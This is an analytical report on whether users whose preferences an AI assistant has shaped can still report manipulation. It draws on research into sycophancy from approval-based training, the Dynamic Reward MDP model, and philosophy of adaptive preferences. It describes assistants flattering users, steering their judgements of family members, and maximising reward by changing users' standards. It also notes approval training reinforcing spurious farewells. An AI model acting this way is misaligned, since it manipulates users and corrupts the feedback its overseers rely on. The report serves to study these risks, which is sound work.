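# Whether users whose preferences an AI has shaped can still report being manipulated

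## What it takes for a user to report manipulation

The companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn how well the assistants work partly from reports, meaning ratings, complaints, survey answers and anything else users say or signal about them. Reports work well when the fault is plain to the user, as with a wrong train time. They are less dependable when the assistant has changed what the user believes, wants or trusts, because the same change may affect how she judges the assistant. Preference shaping means any lasting change of this kind, welcome or unwelcome.

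In January Ruth, a fictional user, tells an assistant about an argument with her brother, and it takes her side. She comes back most evenings for advice about her family. Over the spring the assistant describes her brother as "toxic" and her mother as "narcissistic", and advises her to keep her distance. By June Ruth uses both words herself, has stopped visiting, and gives most replies a thumbs-up. In a survey, she says the assistant helped her see her family clearly. She may be right, but her ratings would look the same if she were wrong.

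Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer AI service. They looked for conversations that could leave a user with distorted beliefs, value judgements that were not her own, or actions at odds with her values. In one group of conversations, about romantic relationships, the assistant gave confident verdicts on users' partners, such as "toxic" and "narcissistic". Users accepted these verdicts and decided to end relationships based on them. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, while each severe form occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations overall. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow any user over several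 months.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses a person's judgement, usually covertly, rather than giving them reasons. There is no generally agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the existing definitions and finds that they depend on four criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

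A system has an incentive to change a person if the change raises the reward that the system receives in training. A causal influence diagram makes this precise. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, features of the world and the reward, and its arrows represent cause and effect. The system has an incentive to control a feature when a path runs from its decisions through that feature to the reward. In Ruth's case, the path would run from the system's replies, through her opinion of her family and then her ratings, to the reward. However, training may never lead the system to exploit such an incentive, and a system can also pick up manipulative habits from human writing without being rewarded for them. Training that adds up reward over many exchanges gives more room for slow influence than training on one reply at a time.

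Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when one can understand its behaviour as reasoning or planning about how to reach some objective. This definition separates a systematic pattern from an accident and implies nothing about a machine's mind. Researchers have not settled on a measure of intent, but one possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts to keep the influence. If flattery stopped working on Ruth and the replies shifted to some other method that kept her agreeing, that would be evidence of intent.

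Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if she knows about it but does not assent. Ruth knows that she is talking to a machine and reads every word of its replies, but she may not know that they lean towards agreement because agreement earned approval during training. It is an open question which kinds of ignorance should count towards covertness.

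Judging whether the assistant harmed Ruth requires comparing how she fared with how she would have fared if it had acted differently. Her state in January is a poor benchmark, since people change anyway, often for the better. A better benchmark is how she would have changed without the assistant, but somebody must then decide whether she would have had a different assistant, a friend's advice or nothing at all.

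Covertness matters most for the study of reports, because users cannot object to influence they cannot see. Incentives and intent bear on whether other users will meet the same influence. Researchers disagree about whether harm belongs in the definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as a harmful subset of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates whether influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. This separation suits the study of reports better, because a user may recognise hidden influence and still be glad of it.

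Users can find it hard to tell manipulation from persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead people to "authentically endorse their new beliefs". Ruth endorses hers, but that alone cannot show whether her endorsement came from argument or repeated flattery. Checking whether the statements were true is not a reliable test either, because true statements can be used to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who recites real recent crashes to keep another person off a plane.

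Some users also ask to be influenced. A student may want a program to build her confidence in mathematics. Ruth might have asked in January for help standing up to an intrusive mother, in which case the change is at least partly the one she wanted. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

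### How approval ratings reach training and product decisions

An approval rating is a user's immediate score for a response or conversation, such as a thumbs-up. Developers can use it to reward later versions of an assistant in training, to choose their training examples, or to help decide whether to release them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the use of user ratings as a reward in training ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An update in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with, flattered or validated users more than was warranted. OpenAI judged that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, in combination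 with other changes.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a separate model to predict whether an assistant's reply would receive a heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. They used the predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. At the heaviest weighting they tried, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, while the helpfulness score fell. The largest gains came in emotionally oriented uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship, which include Ruth's conversations. Users had often given hearts to farewells, so training also reinforced saying "bye", even when nobody was leaving.

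User ratings do not always affect training this much. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. Meta used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking only to help select training examples.

Companies also consult users before a release. In an A/B test, some users receive the new model and others the old one, and the company compares their behaviour. OpenAI went ahead with the April 2025 update partly because the users who tried it seemed to like it. Han and colleagues found that their predicted-heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten model versions, and recommended it as one of several checks on whether to release a model. Nie and colleagues measured engagement in seven-day tests.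 A week is long enough to learn whether people enjoy a model, but Ruth's change took months. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how users' interactions evolve.

### Five steps to a valid complaint

To earn a thumbs-up, a reply only has to please. A valid complaint of manipulation asks much more of the user and of the company:

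1. Noticing: the user notices that she has changed.
2. Tracing: she traces the change to the system.
3. Judging: she judges the change unwelcome.
4. Saying: she says so.
5. Counting: someone who can act on the complaint counts it.

This division is original to this report. It is a simplification, since people can complain that they feel worse without knowing why, and such a complaint may still be useful. But a report that identifies manipulation needs all five steps, and the losses compound. If each step succeeded for half of the people who reached it, about 3% of manipulated users would end up in the count (one half to the fifth power). The one half is arbitrary and only illustrates how quickly the number of complaints could shrink.

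Users are most likely to miss manipulation when it changes them slowly. Ruth turned against her brother over many evenings, and by June she may believe that she always found him difficult. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation is most dangerous when its targets do not fully realise how or why their judgement is being shaped. If a friend showed Ruth her messages from January, she might object at once, since she has everything else she needs to make a complaint.

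Suppose instead that she does notice how hard she has become, and dislikes it, but blames her brother's conduct at a wedding. The assistant's replies make that mistake easy when they restate her suspicions in firmer words, because the conclusions then feel like her own. Someone who drifted from her family for other reasons might also wrongly blame the assistant. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand how a system works, and that asking whether it changed them can itself incline them to say yes.

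Reporting fails differently at the judging step. Ruth notices the change and correctly attributes it to the assistant, but she is grateful for it. In January she thought a good brother turned up when she needed him, but by June she thinks a good brother affirms her feelings. Her brother behaves as he always did and now falls short, while the assistant affirms her feelings every evening. Her standard of comparison, which is what she measures an experience against when she calls it good or bad, has changed.

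Simple deception does not change the standards a user judges by. If the assistant had falsely told Ruth that her brother borrowed money in her name, her bank could show her the truth, and she would be angry by the standards she already held and able to complain. If the assistant has changed her standards, there may be no false belief to correct. Ruth could read a full account of how the company trained the assistant and how her opinions shifted, accept all of it, and still approve. Carroll and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation because manipulation need not create a false belief.

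Good therapy changes the standards people judge by, so a change in a user's standards does not prove manipulation. Philosophers study a related problem under the name "adaptive preferences", meaning preferences that have adjusted to what is available. Reports are hard to rely on because a user can give sincere, well-informed thanks after a harmful change as well as a helpful one.

Sharma and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they searched their December sample for signs that harm had occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no distorted value judgements. They did not conclude that there were none, because their method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. In a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, they did find distorted value judgements, often with expressions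 of regret. A user who regrets a judgement still has, or has recovered, a standard by which it was wrong. A method that relies on users recognising the harm would miss a user like Ruth in June.

Ruth may not report the manipulation even if she sees all of this and regrets it. She may be ashamed, or may just close her account. Sharma and colleagues note that people who realise they acted against their values may never return to the assistant to say so, which is one reason they think their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound. The influence itself can also discourage her from complaining. Some heavily reliant users in their data described the assistant as the only one who understood them, and a person in that position risks losing something she values if she complains.

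Even when a complaint reaches the company, approvals can outweigh it. Ruth's thumbs-down applies to a single reply, while her earlier approvals still count in favour of the replies that changed her, as do those of other users the assistant has influenced in the same way. Something similar happened in April 2025, when some of OpenAI's own expert testers found the new model's behaviour slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive test results. User reports still had some effect in that case. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, after monitoring early use and internal signals that included user feedback.

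### Three questions a report may answer

Ruth said in the survey that the assistant helped her see her family clearly. Her answer combines how she feels, whether she endorses the change in herself, and what caused that change, and different evidence is relevant to each.

| Question | What Ruth might answer in June | What could check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does she feel? | Better than in January | A record of her mood from January |
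| Does she endorse the change? | Yes, entirely | Her wishes before the change, and her view after time away from the assistant |
| What caused it? | She worked it out for herself | A comparison with similar people who used another assistant or none |

Ruth is the best available source on how she feels now, and manipulation does not make her wrong about that. Her comparison with January is less reliable because it depends on memory. A thumbs-up covers even less, since it mostly records how one reply or conversation struck her at the time.

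The user can also say whether she endorses a preference, meaning that on reflection she approves of it or of how she came to have it, but in June she judges this by the standard she holds in June. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them afterwards whether they approve of a change that has occurred. They add that some of these wishes may conflict with platforms' interests, and that respecting certain wishes may be ethically unacceptable.

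Ruth has no special authority on what caused her to stop visiting her mother. She knows what she read and what she now thinks, but she cannot observe how those months would have gone without the assistant. Researchers can estimate an average effect by randomly assigning people to different assistants and comparing the groups, but they could not learn from this whether Ruth would have stopped visiting anyway.

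## Whether approval from a changed person counts as evidence

Ruth endorses the change in herself, but she judges it by a standard that the assistant may have given her. Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI assistants existed, in the case of people who seemed content with very little. They disagree about whether such contentment shows that a person's circumstances are good, and about who may doubt her when she says they are.

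### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox finds that he cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) to explain adaptive preferences and to criticize the kind of utilitarianism that says a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. If a society kept the fox from the grapes, a utilitarian of this kind would see no loss, because the fox does not want them. But the fox stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without. Elster concluded that the fox's preference could hardly justify keeping the grapes from him.

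Not every preference that fits a person's circumstances is adaptive in this sense. Colburn (2011) explains in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that the fox's preference comes from his belief that the grapes are out of reach, not from the grapes' qualities. The change also happens without his knowledge, or "behind the back" of the person, in Elster's phrase. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone recognises her limits and deliberately shapes her wants to fit them, as when a runner with a ruined knee sets out to enjoy swimming.

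The philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to deprivation, where people adjust through lifelong habit rather than after a single disappointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Nussbaum's description of poor working women in India who stay with violent husbands. Some, like Vasanti, regard the violence as "part of women's lot in life". People who adapt this way can report higher wellbeing than their circumstances warrant, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

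The part of the argument that concerns reports has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People often adjust their wants to what they believe they can have.
2. Once they have adjusted, they report satisfaction whether their options are good or bad.
3. A report is evidence of good options only if people are less likely to give it when their options are bad.
4. Therefore, when people who have adjusted report satisfaction, they give no evidence that their options are good.

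### How well the premises hold

It is hard to tell from outside whether a person has adjusted her preferences to her circumstances. Someone who is content with little may have adapted, may never have wanted more, or may have compared her options and chosen the best of a poor set. The fable of the fox and the grapes is also ambiguous. The fox may falsely believe that the grapes are sour, or he may have lost his taste for grapes, and his preference has changed only in the second case.

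Ruth fits the first premise badly. She could have reached her brother the whole time, so she did not turn against him because he was unavailable. Her preference is better described as endogenous, meaning that the process meant to serve it produced or altered it. The argument can still apply to her if the assistant's influence takes the place of the unavailable option. But then someone has to show that the assistant influenced her, and her satisfaction alone is not enough to show this.

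The second premise is too strong, and Nussbaum's own example is evidence against it. Vasanti had adjusted her view of what a wife must put up with, but she still thought the violence was "painful and bad" and could say so. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes something similar among the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. These women say that seclusion severely limits their education and movement, but that it also has benefits, including a reputation for modesty and a higher standing than other Muslim women. A person's overall judgment can adapt while her reports of particular harms stay accurate. Ruth would have to make an overall judgment to answer "Did the assistant help you?", but she could answer "When did you last see your mother?" correctly whatever she now thinks of her mother.

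The third premise is sound, but it allows for degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of people with good options say they are satisfied. If 90% of people with bad options say so too, the answer carries no information. If only 45% of them do, a satisfied answer is twice as likely to come from someone with good options, and an observer who started at even odds should now put the chance that the person has good options at two in three. Approval therefore remains some evidence unless adaptation is complete. The practical difficulty is that nobody knows what percentage of users like Ruth would say they were satisfied if their options were bad.

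Other philosophers accept that people adapt but deny that this is a defect. Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Most people fit their careers to their talents and openings, often without noticing, and nobody thinks their job satisfaction is worthless as a result. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal of an adaptive preference to decide whether it is worth pursuing. On this view, the runner's report that she loves swimming is good evidence, even if she never planned to love it. Ruth's report in June is also good evidence, provided she has reflected on it properly. A difficulty for this view is how much reflection to require. Requiring only a moment's thought would let almost anyone approve of her own preferences, but hardly anyone could review them with full knowledge of every alternative.

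### The charge of paternalism

Doubting what people say about their own lives can be disrespectful and mistaken. Narayan warns against treating women who live under restrictive customs as "compliant dupes of patriarchy". Serene Khader develops the point in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020), which gives three reasons for feminists to be wary of overriding the choices of oppressed people. First, overriding their choices spreads the idea that they are poor judges of their own interests, which is part of how others oppress them. Second, it can leave them worse off. The veiled women Narayan describes depend partly on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because the women are visibly pure, so a reformer who closed it would take away that income. Third, it wastes information, because the people who live under an arrangement are often the first to see what is wrong with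 it and what they would lose by changing it.

Khader concludes that oppressed people who seem mistaken about what would improve their lives are often right, and that outsiders cannot see what they see. This could be true of Ruth. Her mother may have been cruel for years in ways no researcher would find in a transcript, and the word "narcissistic" may have given Ruth a name for something she already knew. If so, an analyst who discounted her thanks would injure her again, because she would have told another person about her mother and not been believed.

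The usual answer is that doubting a report is different from overriding a choice. Khader's main target is hard paternalism, which makes it much harder for people to do what they have chosen. A company that looks for other evidence before it trains on Ruth's thumbs-ups doesn't make anything she does harder. She can go on using the assistant and staying away from her mother. Doubting a preference also doesn't require calling the person incompetent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khader defines adaptive preferences so that they are compatible with autonomy, and Narayan's minimal standard is that a normal adult chooses autonomously if she has no serious impairment and nobody literally coerces her. Ruth easily meets that standard, which gives others a strong reason to leave her alone but is little evidence of whether the assistant treated her well.

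This answer works for research but less well for product changes. If the company makes the assistant less warm and more sceptical, Ruth loses an evening companion she values, and she may have few others. She has what Narayan calls "real stakes" in the present arrangement, so the company should ask her about them before it acts. It should also apply the same standard to a changed user's complaints and thanks, because both can equally be products of influence and trusting only one would decide the answer in advance.

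Taking Ruth's approval at face value is not neutral either, because the company that shaped it also profits from it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a related case in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026). A host offers a guest an ornament from her shelf. She is generous because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself, but her generosity is genuine and she approves of it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks the guest still does some wrong by taking the ornament, though less than if he had threatened her. The guest did nothing to cause the host's generosity, so a company whose product made a user grateful has a weaker claim to rely on her gratitude than the guest has to the ornament.

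### Present endorsement

If neither blanket trust nor blanket doubt is right, we need a way to tell which preferences are a person's own. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked at how a person's present wishes relate to one another. A first-order preference is for something in the world, such as a cigarette. A higher-order preference is about one's own preferences, such as the wish to stop wanting cigarettes. For Frankfurt, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it. For Dworkin, autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values.

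The approach handles some kinds of influence well. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but makes the user strongly desire another dose every morning. The addict has a free lifetime supply, so he gets what he wants every day, yet most people would not want to become him. Frankfurt and Dworkin can explain this by pointing out that he wants the drug but does not want to want it. A user who checks an app forty times a day and wishes she did not is in the same position. On this view, her complaint is valid evidence despite her heavy use, which is not evidence of approval.

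But whatever influences a preference can also influence the person's attitude to it. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a Deferential Wife who wears what her husband likes, moves cities for his career, and counts her own interests as less important than his. She appears to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so by Frankfurt's standard it is her own, and many feminist philosophers take this as a reason to revise the standard. Marilyn Friedman's example is an even harder case for that standard. A woman brought up to obey her husband has a strong desire not to wash the dishes, and an equally strong desire to be rid of such disobedient desires. Dworkin's theory seems to favour the desire to be obedient, but Friedman argues, and Colburn agrees, that her reluctance to wash the dishes may be more truly hers.

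Adding further levels of reflection does not help, because upbringing or an assistant can also shape how a person views her own reflection. Friedman's example still suggests looking for older feelings that conflict with a person's new outlook. Suppose Ruth misses her brother on his birthday and tells the assistant that she is annoyed with herself for it. Her message as a whole endorses her new outlook, but the feeling of missing him conflicts with that outlook and predates it. A survey that recorded only her considered view would leave that feeling out.

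Andrea Westlund proposes a more demanding condition. She argues that a woman can be freely and authentically committed to a norm that subordinates her, as long as she is answerable to others for the commitment. We could test this in Ruth's case by putting her brother's side of the story to her and seeing whether she engages with it. That is a better check than asking whether she is happy with her views, but an assistant that has coached her for months may also have supplied her answers.

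### How the preference came about

The alternative is to look at how a preference formed. Almost every preference has outside causes, so a historical test has to specify which kinds are objectionable. Under one version, a cause is objectionable if the person would have resisted the change had she known how it was coming about.

Elster needs to distinguish adaptation from character planning in a way that explains why adaptation is worse, and Colburn shows how hard this is. Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. Adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger, which doesn't make anyone less autonomous. Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences while higher-order preferences shape planned ones. The wife in Friedman's example is a counterexample, since her higher-order wish to be obedient may suppress her reluctance without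 her noticing.

Colburn himself attributes the fault to covert influence, which he defines as an explanation of which the person is necessarily unaware. The fox cannot think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour, whereas someone can know exactly why she is hungry and remain hungry. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn treats preferences as authentic when they have no covert explanation, and he holds that only satisfying authentic preferences makes a person's life go better. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, objects that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences formed through covert influence. The objection has some force, because a preference with an embarrassing origin can still be a good one to have. It has less force when the question is about evidence, because a preference can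 be good even though the person's approval of it does not show that it is.

Any test that relies on what the person would have done faces the objection that someone has to answer for her. If Ruth answers in June, she may say that she would not have resisted, but she is judging by her June standards. Ruth in January seems a fairer judge because she has not yet changed, and one way to get that earlier judgment is to ask people in advance which changes they would accept. But in January she does not know what living with the change is like.

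Pettigrew gives an example in which the earlier self is the worse judge. Holt never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. While raising the child, Holt comes to value being a parent, and play that once looked dull now seems to build a bond. The earlier Holt would have resisted, but Pettigrew thinks Holt's later consent to a second child would be fully effective. Giving the earlier self a veto would block changes like Holt's, but giving it to the later self would block almost nothing. Formal models of systems that change people also have to rest on an assumption about which self's judgment counts.

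### A music teacher and a flattering assistant

Daniel, another fictional person, is fourteen and finds string quartets dull. His teacher puts him in one, and every week for three years she has him play the second violin part and then listen for it in recordings. At seventeen he loves quartets and is glad that she persisted. Now suppose that Ruth's brother is no worse than most brothers, that the assistant took her side because agreement had earned approval in training, and that she has lost a good relationship for nothing. Then Ruth's change, unlike Daniel's, is not for the better, whatever she thinks of it.

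| Question | Daniel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Does the person endorse the change now? | Yes | Yes |
| Would the later self, knowing the history, have resisted? | No | No |
| Would the earlier self have resisted? | Quite possibly | Probably |
| Would the influence have worked in full view? | Yes | Perhaps not |

Both changes pass the present endorsement test. They also pass the historical test if the later self answers it. If the earlier self answers, both may fail, since a fourteen-year-old who learned that he would one day give up football for rehearsals might well have refused to start. Each version of the test gets one of the two cases wrong.

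Only Colburn's criterion separates Daniel's case from Ruth's. The teacher could have explained her whole method to Daniel in the first lesson, and the listening exercises would have worked just as well. If Ruth had read in January, in a notice above each reply, that the assistant leaned towards agreement because users had rewarded it, she might have given its verdicts on her brother less weight. Researchers could test whether the notice has this effect by showing it to some users and not to others, without relying on Ruth's opinion in January or in June. If people are influenced just as much when they know about the lean, the influence was not covert in Colburn's sense and is not objectionable by his criterion.

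Pettigrew also compares the mechanisms that change preferences by how much room each leaves a person to make up her own mind. Threats leave little room. A society that presents people with only one view may leave them room, but it deprives them of the resources to use it, especially alternative ways of thinking. Close attention to the thing itself leaves a person both the room and the resources, so Holt's new preference passes this test. Daniel's does too, because he spent three years with the music and could have gone on disliking it.

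Ruth's case is less clear than it looks, because she spent most of her evenings thinking about her brother, and Pettigrew allows that attention to a memory can be enough. He borrows an example from Iris Murdoch, in which a woman reflects on her daughter-in-law and comes to see her as "refreshingly simple" where she had once seemed vulgar. But Ruth lacked other ways of seeing her brother. The assistant offered one account of him, and as her visits stopped she had fewer chances to find that it was wrong. Other people can check facts like these. Transcripts would show whether the assistant ever offered a kinder reading, and Ruth can say whom else she talked to and how often she saw her brother. Her reports describe the process that changed her, so they are useful even to someone who distrusts her verdict on it.

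### Life-satisfaction scores

Governments and researchers already rely on people's overall verdicts on their lives. A standard survey question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. The UK Treasury uses life satisfaction as its main measure when it appraises how policies affect wellbeing. Supporters like it because it lets people judge their own lives. In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2025), the philosopher Michael Plant examines the theory that a person's wellbeing consists in her own judgement of how her life is going, which would make these scores the ideal measure.

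Plant's main objection is that a person's judgement of his life can change while the life stays the same. He imagines someone who decides one day that studying philosophy is all that matters and, having studied some, judges that his life could not be going better. The next day he decides that all that matters is being King of England, and judges that his life could not be going worse. The theory implies that his wellbeing really did fall from the highest level to the lowest overnight. It also implies that anyone could reach the maximum just by lowering her standards far enough.

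Plant thinks the survey scores capture something important even though the theory is false. They predict behaviour; for example, people who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them. The scores may work well enough in ordinary use, since few people change their standards suddenly. They work less well when someone else is changing the respondent's standards. If Ruth scored her life at 5 in January and 8 in June, the increase could mean that her life had improved or that her standards had changed. Influence can also lower a score, just as Ruth's new standard lowered her opinion of her brother.

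One alternative is to ask about feelings, as in the Day Reconstruction Method, where people divide the previous day into episodes and recall how they felt in each. Their answers depend less on a standard for life as a whole, so changing what a person values should affect them less. But a flattering conversation is pleasant, so it would count in the assistant's favor on a measure of feelings.

The philosopher Wayne Sumner, the leading defender of the life-satisfaction theory, tries to repair it by requiring that satisfaction be authentic. A person's satisfaction must not depend on ignorance, as a husband's does when he is content only because he does not know about his wife's affairs. She must also have formed her approval in the normal way, without manipulation. Plant replies that these conditions still let people change their standards at will. On Sumner's view, Ruth's 8 is a sign of wellbeing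 only if nobody manipulated her into it, so an AI company cannot use the 8 as proof that it did not manipulate her.

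## Models and simulations of systems rewarded for approval

Economists face a version of the problem with Ruth's life-satisfaction score. They judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, but the economy also changes those preferences. Computer scientists have since built this problem into formal models of AI systems, and have trained language models on simulated approval to see what the models learn.

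### A measuring rod that changes length

Standard economic theory assumes that preferences are fixed and come from outside the economy, as Jacobs (2016) notes in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*. This assumption lets an economist compare two policies by asking which gives people more of what they want, without deciding what they ought to want.

Endogenous preferences remove this fixed yardstick. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares them to a measuring rod whose length depends on the table it is supposed to measure. Suppose someone used to a basket of goods A prefers it to basket B, but would prefer B after getting used to B. Neither ranking is obviously the right one.

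Von Weizsäcker thinks that preferences can still be used to measure welfare if we know how they change. He assumes that people come to value what they have more highly than they would if they had something else. He calls such preferences adaptive, which is close to Elster's meaning but also covers ordinary habit. He then asks whether a person can get from one basket of goods to another by a series of improvements, judging each step by the preferences she holds at the time. If preferences are adaptive and certain technical conditions hold, such a series never leads back to its starting point, so the baskets can be ranked consistently. He proved this for two goods in *Notes on endogenous change of tastes* (1971) and extended the proof to any number in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005). Someone who instead tires of whatever she has could end up back where she started, even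 though she judged every step an improvement.

A consistent ranking doesn't show that the changed person is better off. It can place B above A because small, welcome steps lead from A to B, even if the person at A would have refused B outright. This may have happened to Ruth in the spring. Each evening's advice pleased her, though in January the idea of cutting off her family might have appalled her. Von Weizsäcker regards some changes of this kind as a strength of markets, since an entrepreneur can introduce a product that most people would have voted against but approve of once they have it. An AI company could say the same about its assistant. But in the basic model, a consumer chooses within a budget and her tastes follow from what she has consumed. An assistant trained on approval is an additional party that selects the steps for the approval they bring.

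### A decision process in which the judge can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this additional party mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that learns from rewards, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step and never changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

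A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process adds the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. In Ruth's case, one step would go as follows:

1. The conversation is in a state s, in which Ruth has described an argument with her brother, and Ruth is in a cognitive state θ.
2. The assistant takes an action a, such as agreeing with her.
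3. A transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probabilities of what happens next in the conversation and of what Ruth's cognitive state will be afterwards.
4. A reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), scores the step. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so Ruth in January and Ruth in June can score the same step differently.

In the model, each version of a person can also score steps that a different version of her would experience. For example, Ruth in January can have a view about what the assistant should say to Ruth in June.

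An ordinary Markov decision process has no variable θ for the user's cognitive state. The system maximises the sum of R(s, a, s′) over all steps, and the model does not specify whose judgement R records. In practice, the timing of the ratings determines this. If users rate each reply as they read it, the system maximises the sum of R_θt(s, a, s′), where θt is the user's cognitive state at step t. It can increase this sum by giving better replies or by moving the user into a cognitive state in which she gives higher scores. Developers who assume that her preferences are fixed will interpret both kinds of increase as better service.

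Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. He scores a step without them at 10 and a step with them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who scores a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. Over three steps, leaving Bob alone earns 30. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100, then 100, then 100, for a total of 100, so converting him earns the highest total score.

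The paper proves a more general result for models with two cognitive states, where the user can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward after the influence is higher than the best average without it, influence is optimal for a system that maximizes total reward over enough steps. Looking only one step ahead doesn't solve the problem, because such a system will keep serving clickbait that pleases a reader now but reduces her trust later. A system that looks further ahead may stop.

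Influence here means any difference between how the person changes and how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. This is broader than the earlier definition of incentives, which used causal diagrams, because it also counts changes that are only a side effect of the system pursuing reward.

### Eight objectives and one user

A developer could try to remove the ambiguity by stating whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that do this, and invented ratings for Ruth show how they differ. Suppose each month from January to June the assistant either leaves her view of her family alone or shapes it. If her view is left alone, Ruth rates each month 6. Once her view has been shaped, she rates each month of her new life 9. Her earlier self would rate one of these new months 3, and her shaped self would rate a month of her old life 4. The change takes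 effect after January, so her earlier self still rates January.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Total if left alone | Total if shaped | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Ruth as she is each month | 36 | 48 | Shape her |
| Final reward | Ruth as she is at the end | 36 | 54 | Shape her |
| Initial reward | Ruth as she was at the start | 36 | 18 | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Ruth as she would have been without the assistant | 36 | 18 | Leave her alone |
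| Constrained real-time reward | Ruth as she is each month, with influence forbidden | 36 | Forbidden | Leave her alone |
| Myopic reward | Ruth as she is now, for this month only | 6 in January | 3 in January | Leave her alone |
| Privileged reward | One self, chosen in advance | 36 (earlier) or 24 (shaped) | 18 (earlier) or 54 (shaped) | Depends on the self chosen |
| ParetoUD | Every self, compared with doing nothing | Acceptable by definition | Earlier self objects | Leave her alone |

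Real-time reward favours shaping because five months at 9 outweigh one month at 3. Final reward favours it more strongly because the shaped Ruth also rates January, which removes the low early score. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual way of training language models on human feedback to final reward, because people score a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Both objectives count a 9 from one self as worth more than a 6 from another. Von Weizsäcker rejects such comparisons, and the example shows why they are risky. If shaping only makes Ruth score everything three points more generously, the corrected real-time total for shaping falls from 48 to 33, and leaving her alone becomes the better choice.

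Initial reward protects Ruth in January, but it can also keep people from questioning harmful preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Initial reward can even push someone away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. The assistant makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he then scores every step at −10.

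Natural shifts reward lets the standard change, but only as it would have changed without the assistant, so it gives no credit for helping someone develop better standards than she would have reached alone. It also fails in Derek's case, because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. Constrained real-time reward avoids his misery by forbidding influence, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. A tutor or therapist that must leave its users exactly as they would have been without it is of little use.

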